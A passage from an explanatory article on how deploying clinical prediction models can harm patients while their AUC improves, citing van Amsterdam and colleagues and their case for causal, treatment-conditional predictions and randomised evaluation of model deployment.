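The model ranks patients better after its use has harmed some of them, because the patients it predicted would die sooner now do so more often. When doctors use a model to help patients, its ranking can get worse. For example, if half the patients have a 30% risk of a heart attack and the other half have a 10% risk, giving the high-risk half a drug that lowers their risk to 15% reduces the AUC from 0.66 to 0.56.

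Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove results of this kind for a single yes-or-no feature and a previous policy of treating either everyone or no one. Telling harm from benefit in that setting requires knowing the change in AUC, the previous policy, and whether the predicted outcome is desirable. They also show that if a model's probabilities are correct both before and after doctors start using it, its use has not changed anyone's outcome. Their example is hypothetical, so it shows that such harm can occur but not how often.

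van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024), in *From algorithms to action*, explain why this differs from the usual warning that correlation is not causation. That warning concerns treatments, outcomes and patient characteristics that are all in the historical data. The model's output is not in those data, and introducing it changes how doctors choose treatments. More records or a more flexible algorithm can't solve the problem, because an ordinary prediction assumes that doctors will continue to treat patients as before.

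They recommend models that predict the outcome under each possible treatment:

P(y | do(treatment), x)

Randomised trials provide suitable data for this, though they are often too small to cover many patient characteristics. Ordinary records can be enough if they include all the confounders and if similar patients received different treatments.

Researchers can test the effect of introducing a model by giving it to randomly chosen groups of doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Such a trial would be hard to justify for the pneumonia model, because doctors who followed the model would withhold intensive care from patients with asthma.
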